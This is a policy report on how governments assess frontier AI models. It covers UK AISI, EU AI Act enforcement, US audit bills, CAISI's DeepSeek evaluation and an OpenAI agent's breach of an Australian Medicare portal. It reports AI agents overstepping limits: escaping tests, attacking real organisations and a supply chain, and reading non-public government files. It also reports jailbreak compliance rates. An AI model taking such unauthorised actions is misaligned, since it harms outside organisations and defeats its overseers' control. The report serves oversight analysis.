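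Brundage's point suggests that Britain has some leverage. If UK AISI finds dangers that CAISI lacks the staff to find, the United States loses those findings when it shuts the institute out. The quick reversal fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well, and American officials could remove the advantage by giving CAISI more money. Britain would have more leverage if a developer that refused access also lost something besides the institute's expertise, such as sales.

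*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense because developers may share less with testers who can also punish them.

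Such a law would work better against a reluctant company than against a US government determined to block access. If the US government merely asked a developer to withhold a model, the developer could reply that British law required it to hand the model over. If it imposed an export control, the developer would have to obey and might leave the British market to avoid breaking British law. That would keep an uninspected model out of the British market, but Britain would still not know how the model could be used from abroad against British networks.

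Anthropic's response to the committee shows that a British request can achieve little without legal force. In November, Byrne asked about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research. Anthropic replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information because of commercial sensitivity. In the same letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company also said that it greatly values its work with UK AISI. The two positions are consistent because Anthropic chooses what to share with the committee and with UK AISI.

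### The institute's own testing incident

A developer or host state also has to trust an assessor to run dangerous tests safely. In August, during a routine test of hacking ability, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident itself. On 1 October it described how it had changed the security of its tests and said that work remained. Later that month, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services the target relies on.

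The American official who spoke to Politico cited the security of US systems, not this incident. Still, a government that wanted to refuse access could now argue that British testing had put outsiders at risk. That two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have had similar failures in their own tests would weaken this argument.

UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave and was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 was safer, but it did not get the new model and so could not do this before release. Ticong reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

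### The partnership with Canada

In October, Britain and Canada renewed an AI safety partnership they first announced in May 2024. According to the text printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will develop interoperable security standards, so that each can recognise practices that meet the other's. They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reporting. They will also hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, the risks they pose and how to test them.

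This could get Canada findings sooner than building an institute as large as Britain's. Staff exchanges could also give its people more practice running tests, and intelligence channels are better suited than a public report for sharing details of an unfixed security flaw. UK AISI made a similar agreement with Australia's institute in May to share research findings and work on best practices.

The commitments on testing are weaker than those on standards. The governments say only that they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the text contains no promise to give Canada access to any model. Britain may also be unable to share everything it learns, because a developer could make confidentiality a condition of access.

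The two countries would still depend on Washington if they used Five Eyes channels, because the United States belongs to the alliance. If Britain shared a detailed report on an American model against Washington's wishes, it would risk losing access to the next model. The two governments could start with models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, because neither a developer nor a host state can withhold them.

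## Assessments backed by law in the European Union and US states

Under the EU's AI Act, agreed in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a formal demand for information. Anthropic, by contrast, faced no fine when it declined to give a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models on behalf of all 27 member states, which makes it the clearest existing case of many governments sharing one assessor with legal powers.

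The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office oversees the models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

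### From an alert to a fine

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can prompt an inquiry under Article 90 of the Act by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, provide for paying the experts, who are expected to be independent of every AI provider. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can also act without one.

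Under Article 91, the Commission can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on models and other evidence of compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge a developer without reliable information. The Commission can fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers, as well as for not answering.

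*Article 92* (European Commission) also lets the AI Office test a model itself. The office can do this when the documents were not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and to request "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's activity. A developer that recorded the testers' prompts could learn what they were looking for and adjust the model to pass.

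On paper, Article 92 gives better access to a model than METR has at Anthropic, where METR usually cannot see the architecture. But METR may learn more about the company, since Article 92 gives no right to interview employees or read their messages. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. It adds that access alone would not be enough, because developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose those decisions.

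The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. It can select them from the scientific panel or a standing list, or recruit them through a tender. A developer may object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but the Commission decides whether the objection is valid. When it assesses independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

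That rule removes much of the commercial pressure that Accenture faces at Anthropic, but it also makes it harder to appoint the evaluators who know most about this work. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The Commission could still appoint them, since it only has to take such contracts into account. If it applied the rule strictly, it would have to choose from academics and smaller firms that have probably never worked inside a frontier developer.

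Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

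### The code of practice and outside evaluators

Most leading developers plan to show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way.

Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer fails to find qualified evaluators despite a reasonable effort, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

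Both exceptions could matter a lot. Developers release new versions every few months, and each could qualify for the first exception. Evaluators are in short supply, so a developer could qualify for the second without acting in bad faith. The developer also picks the evaluator, which creates a conflict of interest that Article 92 avoids. After release, signatories should give a suitable number of external evaluators free access for continued monitoring.

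Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that the AI Act requires the use of external experts to test very capable models (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This goes further than the Act's wording. Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and conduct adversarial tests, but it does not say that an outsider must do so. The explicit promise to use outsiders is in the code, so a company that has not signed it, such as Meta, could argue that thorough internal tests are enough. The EU's courts might have to settle the point.

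### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office first used its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives 24 August. The office sent one set of requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

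The Commission has since said that it sent over 30 requests. Most were probably about copyright and training data rather than dangerous models.

Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information", a label that can matter in EU law. Mondaq explains that when the AI Office investigates AI systems, as opposed to models, nobody has to answer a simple request, but a company that does can be fined for misleading statements. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes requests under Article 91 as binding. The companies answered, though a developer that wanted to delay could still try to exploit the ambiguity of the title.

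By September, several developers had disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission also said it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

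In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

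On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If so, a better reporting duty would not fix the problem, because the companies would not know about some of the incidents.

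Virkkunen also said other companies had had incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a Google test. The November questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, so even the Commission may find it hard to compare all the main developers.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not publicly used its power to test either company's models.

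### Whether the Act covers testing

The Commission's first big case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also complain that the Act does not apply to the testing phase.

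Regnier disagrees. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). Bloomberg's sources suggested more narrowly that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The narrower argument seems better to me. Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may come from development as well as from sale or use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. But the duty applies to developers with a model on the EU market, so it is easier to apply to further tests of a model already on sale there than to an experimental model that has never been available there. The answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved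 could therefore decide the case.

### Staff and outside help

The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office had about 125 staff in autumn 2026. Benifei said this was nowhere near enough. Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office also has to handle copyright, paperwork from dozens of companies and legal proceedings, so its technical team is probably smaller than UK AISI's.

The Commission can buy some of the missing expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, covering subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would pay for roughly nine AAL-2 audits at the costs Brundage and his co-authors estimated, though the Commission wanted help developing tests as well as running them.

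Funding does not guarantee access, however. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months for Anthropic's Mythos because the US government had restricted the model's release abroad (Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*). An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. ENISA negotiated for access, and the Commission did not order it under Article 92, but a formal order would meet the same kind of obstacle.

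### What member governments see and decide

Each member government has a representative on the AI Board, which coordinates how the countries apply the Act. The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model but does not need the Board's approval, so no single government can veto a test. Article 92 does not entitle member governments to a copy of the results, and the Commission has to protect business secrets, so a government may learn that an evaluation is planned but never see the evidence it produces.

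National authorities have more limited access to information. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The start date of the rules for most high-risk systems has moved to December 2027, so this option will be of limited use until then.

Member governments keep control over their own purchases and national security, so Germany could stop its ministries from buying a model that Spain continues to use. But member governments have given up the power to act alone against a general-purpose model under the Act, since only the Commission can request its withdrawal from the EU market. The Commission can therefore respond for all 27 member states, without the separate national decisions that weaken most joint assessments. However, a government that finds the evidence alarming has to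 persuade the Commission to use that power.

### If a developer refused access

Suppose an American developer with annual turnover of €50 billion sells a model in the EU and refuses to let the Commission test it. The case could proceed as follows.

1. The AI Office requests documents under Article 91 and finds that they do not establish whether the developer complies. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
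2. After consulting the Board, the Commission formally requests access under Article 92. Its decision gives the reasons, the technical means, the deadline and the possible fine. The developer refuses.
3. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the file.
4. The Commission imposes a fine of up to €1.5 billion. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because refusing access is itself an infringement. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.
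5. If the developer still refuses, the Commission can ask it under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw the model. Ignoring that request could bring a second fine.

The last step, withdrawing a model from the market, is legally the hardest because a developer that refuses access also deprives the Commission of the test results that would best justify it. The Commission could rely on other evidence, such as incident reports or an alert from the scientific panel, but a court might find a ban disproportionate if the only proven offence was a refusal to cooperate.

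Under its July rules, the European Commission can act faster by temporarily keeping a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. The refusal would meet the infringement condition but would not by itself show an urgent risk.

American pressure would be most effective before the second step, when the Commission could quietly decide not to ask. The EU official who spoke to AFP said the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends so heavily on their technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target these firms. Such accusations have not stopped the Commission in the past. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. But losing a model that European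 companies use every day would be harder for Europeans to accept than a change to how Google displays search results.

The US government could also intervene at the second step by banning the export of the model's weights or source code while still allowing Europeans to use the model through an API. The developer could then offer the Commission ordinary access and say that US law forbids anything more. The Commission would have to either accept a weaker test or fine the company for obeying US law.

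Limited staff would matter less if the developer refused access, because punishing a refusal mainly takes lawyers. The shortage of testers would be more serious if the developer gave in, because the Commission would suddenly need people who could make use of employee-level access to a frontier model.

### State laws in Illinois and California

No American state has an assessor like the AI Office. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Smaller developers are exempt, which is reasonable given the cost of an audit, but a small company with a very capable model might go unexamined.

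Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor's hope of repeat business could still bias the result. But the law improves on voluntary assessment, since a developer that receives a harsh report can look for a different auditor but cannot abandon audits.

The findings of an Illinois audit should apply fairly well for governments elsewhere, because a developer is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for Illinois and Canada. However, a foreign ministry would need to know what standard the auditor applied, what the auditor was allowed to see and what the company removed before publication. Illinois law gives the ministry no right to the full report, but the ministry could ask the developer for a copy as a condition of a public contract. Annual audits would also be out of date for most of the year, because developers finish several models in that time.

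California lawmakers have worked on a different problem, deciding who is fit to be an auditor. SB 813, in its 2025 text, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued it over harm the certified model caused. Developers would have chosen among the approved organisations, so the scheme was open to Scholl's objection that companies shop for the most accommodating assessor. A foreign government would have learned from a certificate that a model met one organisation's criteria, but would still have had to find out how strict those criteria were.

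AB 1405, also from 2025, is more modest. Its original text would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, without requiring any developer to commission an audit. This could be useful abroad, because a small country that cannot assess an American developer could at least check whether the developer's auditor had a record of complaints.

### The FRONTIER Act

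A federal law could override much of this. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risks, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan were among those who introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

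The government would license competing organisations to verify that developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is a serious gap in the bill. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer for withholding documents long before anyone gets hurt.

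A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The dispute is more about state laws than about these reviews. Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If it passed, Illinois's audits might never take place in their current form.

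*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing a Politico report, says that Trahan was rewriting the bill by the end of November and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. METR's evidence about Anthropic was most heavily redacted on this subject.

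The bill will expire if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Its supporters can then reintroduce it, and the committee that handles it will have a Democratic majority, with Frank Pallone in line to become chairman (Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and their majority in each chamber is too small to override a veto from a president who opposes regulating AI. A version without Republican support would therefore probably fail, and Illinois's law would remain in place for 2028.

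## Three government decisions and the evidence behind them

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor Illinois had publicly forced a developer to undergo a test, but governments had already acted on particular models and incidents without such powers. In 2025 the US government published an unfavourable evaluation of a Chinese developer's models, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new models. Australia promised new laws after an OpenAI agent got into a government website. The order of events matters as well as the quality of the evidence, because a government can ignore good evidence or look for support only after it has decided.

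### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models' weights. The evaluation compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

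| Subject | Result | What NIST's summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | Whether the gap matters for a buyer's own work |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks | How the other US models compare; the cost of running DeepSeek on one's own computers |
| Agents following malicious instructions | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to do so than US frontier models | How often each model did so |
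| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, US reference models with 8% | Results with other jailbreaking techniques |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | How many each model repeated |

The jailbreaking result is probably the most useful to a foreign ministry. NIST gives both rates, and the gap between them is much larger than the ten-point gap that different prompting produced in the International Network's pilot. The figure for malicious instructions is harder to use without the underlying rates, because "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. NIST says in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but the figure below it covers only one American model.

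Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The adversary label also appeared in press coverage abroad, for example in South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). The administration had adopted this framing before CAISI reported any results. In President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's tasks included looking for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

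CAISI ran the same kinds of test on American models and reported their failures too, so the framing does not make the measurements wrong. But Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond them. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to manipulate is not evidence about foreign models in general, which for a ministry in Canada or Japan include OpenAI's.

Several governments had acted against DeepSeek long before CAISI's evaluation, so the results cannot have caused those decisions. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned its products from government devices in February. In March, Reuters reported that bureaus of the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had also banned DeepSeek from their devices.

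The Italian order also addressed a different problem, DeepSeek's handling of personal data, whereas CAISI measured how the models behaved. A ministry that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers could avoid sending data to the company, but its staff would still be using a model that was very easy to jailbreak. CAISI's evaluation gave governments a second reason for caution, which would be most relevant to those that had not yet decided.

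### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive on the afternoon of 12 June 2026, after the company had already released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive was narrower than a complete halt on release. The following week, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* cited the case when it reported that the United States could "completely halt the release of a model".

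Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive cited national security authorities and required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

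A rule about nationality is very hard to apply to a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. A developer may know which country a customer pays from, but it probably does not know every user's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed to check citizenship. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was aimed at foreigners, but American customers lost the models too.

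The public evidence for the decision is thin and comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described a possible way around Fable's safeguards only verbally. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It concluded that the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

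Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence look weak. It was also inferring which report had persuaded the government, and officials may have had intelligence they did not share. But if its account is roughly right, a single report from outside the organised testing programme led to the withdrawal of two commercial models.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

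The narrow jailbreak that Anthropic describes is therefore compatible with the test results. The company and the government disagreed about how serious a weakness must be before a government withdraws a model, and more testing could not have settled that. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

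The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the order rested on a misunderstanding, but the government may also have lifted them because the company strengthened the safeguards or gave other assurances.

Other governments had reason to worry whichever explanation is right, because any ministry that had started to use Fable 5 lost it without a say in the decision. At a meeting of policy specialists in Ottawa that BetaKit attended the week after the order, one advocate said that people working at frontier developers doubted whether the US government was reliable and acting in good faith. The advocate spoke anonymously and was passing on other people's views, so this is weak evidence of what people at those developers thought.

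### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

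| Date in Australia | Event | Time since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Nearly 8 weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Nearly 12 weeks |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 12 weeks |
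| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | Over 12 weeks |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 13 weeks |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | Nearly 14 weeks |

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September to discuss working together on AI. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach weeks before the meeting, though this does not establish that Altman knew about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese later expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman and criticised the delay. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

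The government's first public account was incomplete. Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

OpenAI gave that figure around the time of a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian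 inquiry*).

Kwon promised that OpenAI would now tell affected organisations immediately, even if it had only partial information. He said it had recently alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also supported a legal duty to report such incidents.

On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave Australian security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

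On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by government agencies. He announced a new regulator that could penalise companies and evaluate models independently (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* lists six duties that developers might face, including allowing independent evaluation of their models. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government plans to put the measures into a bill in 2027 that would extend mandatory evaluation to open models.

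Some of these commitments are weaker than the headlines suggest. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It also asked for options, not a finished proposal, on a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI broke no current law, but also that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

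The link between evidence and decision is much clearer here than for DeepSeek or Fable 5. The government commissioned the review because of OpenAI's notification and then adopted the review's recommendations. But the government was already preparing AI laws, so the breach probably affected their content and urgency more than whether Australia would legislate. Policy experts quoted by Reuters say the breach could lead to tougher laws and add to tensions with Washington over Australia's ban on social media for teenagers (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*).

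The effect on Australia's diplomacy is harder to establish. On 21 September, Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for control of frontier models, and the government used the breach to bolster its case for joining, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Albanese's office had learned of the breach only two days before, which left very little time for it to change the country's position.

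Outsiders also cannot judge how good the evidence behind the 18 recommendations was, because the government published the recommendations without the review's findings. One of the agencies that worked on the review was Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered and whose staff had missed the email for a day and a half. An outside assessor might have been franker about the government's own mistakes.

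### What a joint assessment would have changed

**DeepSeek.** DeepSeek's weights are public, so a joint evaluation would have been easy to arrange. Several institutes could have added a European model to the comparison and published the results without remarks about American dominance. A government that distrusts the United States would have had more reason to believe the 94% figure if an institute from a country with no competing product had reproduced it.

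CAISI later took a step towards this by assessing Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Britain has less at stake commercially than the United States, but it is too close a US ally for its involvement to reassure everyone. Joint testing would probably have made CAISI's results more credible without leading to many new bans, because the governments most worried about DeepSeek had already acted on other grounds.

**Fable 5.** The US government and UK AISI had both examined the safeguards, so joint testing had in a sense already taken place. Other governments still lacked a quick, credible judgment on the jailbreak that apparently prompted the order. A joint team could have tried the technique on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and reported whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new. Other governments could then have warned the operators of vulnerable systems if it did, or would have had grounds to ask the US government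 to restore access if it did not.

However, the order as Anthropic describes it applied to every foreign national, so the team's foreign members would have lost access just when their governments needed their judgment. An agreement for a joint assessor would therefore need an export-control exemption for its staff, negotiated with the United States before any dispute. Even with that exemption, the US government could read the team's report and keep the order in place.

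**The Medicare breach.** METR had published a relevant outside assessment, its report on possible rogue deployments, a month before the intrusion. An Australian official who read it would have had good reason to worry about internal agents, but no way to know that one would enter an old statistics portal.

Early access to OpenAI's models might not have helped much either. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", and better maintenance of the portal might have prevented it. The government's earlier advice to its agencies therefore looks fairly sound in this case. It had told them to fix basic weaknesses first and said they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026).

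A joint assessor could have made the most difference between 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of the breach, and 10 September, when it sent the email. An assessor with access to incident records and a duty to warn affected governments might have spared Australia most of that four-week delay. Access without that duty would not have been enough. METR and Redwood Research were investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that month, but an assessor investigating one incident has little reason to search the records of others.

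Australia was responsible for the next nine days. *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) described plans for a national body that would test advanced systems, but the institute learned of the breach no earlier than the prime minister's office did. Australia could fix this cheaply by giving every developer a single contact point staffed at all hours.

No joint assessor could have taken over the search for the breach. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, and said around the time of the hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for further incidents. An assessor could check whether the developer's search was thorough, for example by planting a few known incidents in the records and seeing whether the developer finds them.

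Many governments would find the result useful. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. Australia had to rely on Anthropic's word, as would any other government that asked it the same question.

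## Shared audits of medical devices and aviation safety

In medicine and aviation, a government that cannot check a foreign company's claims itself can often rely on someone else's inspection. Five medical device regulators use reports from a single audit of each manufacturer, and a United Nations agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines. In both systems, governments share the findings, and each decides what to do about them.

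### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) examines a manufacturer's quality management system, the procedures and records used to control how it designs, makes and monitors its products. The members are Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, Brazil's Anvisa, Health Canada, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Japan's health ministry and its device agency, PMDA. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, an international forum of regulators began work on the programme in 2012, and the pilot ran from 2014 to 2016.

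The EU, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization are observers, which can attend meetings but generally do not use the audits in place of their own checks. Kenya, Mexico and South Korea are among the eight affiliates.

The members jointly recognise private certification companies, such as BSI and TÜV SÜD, to carry out the audits, and one recognition decision counts in all five jurisdictions. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026) reports that there were 15 of these auditing organisations by March 2026.

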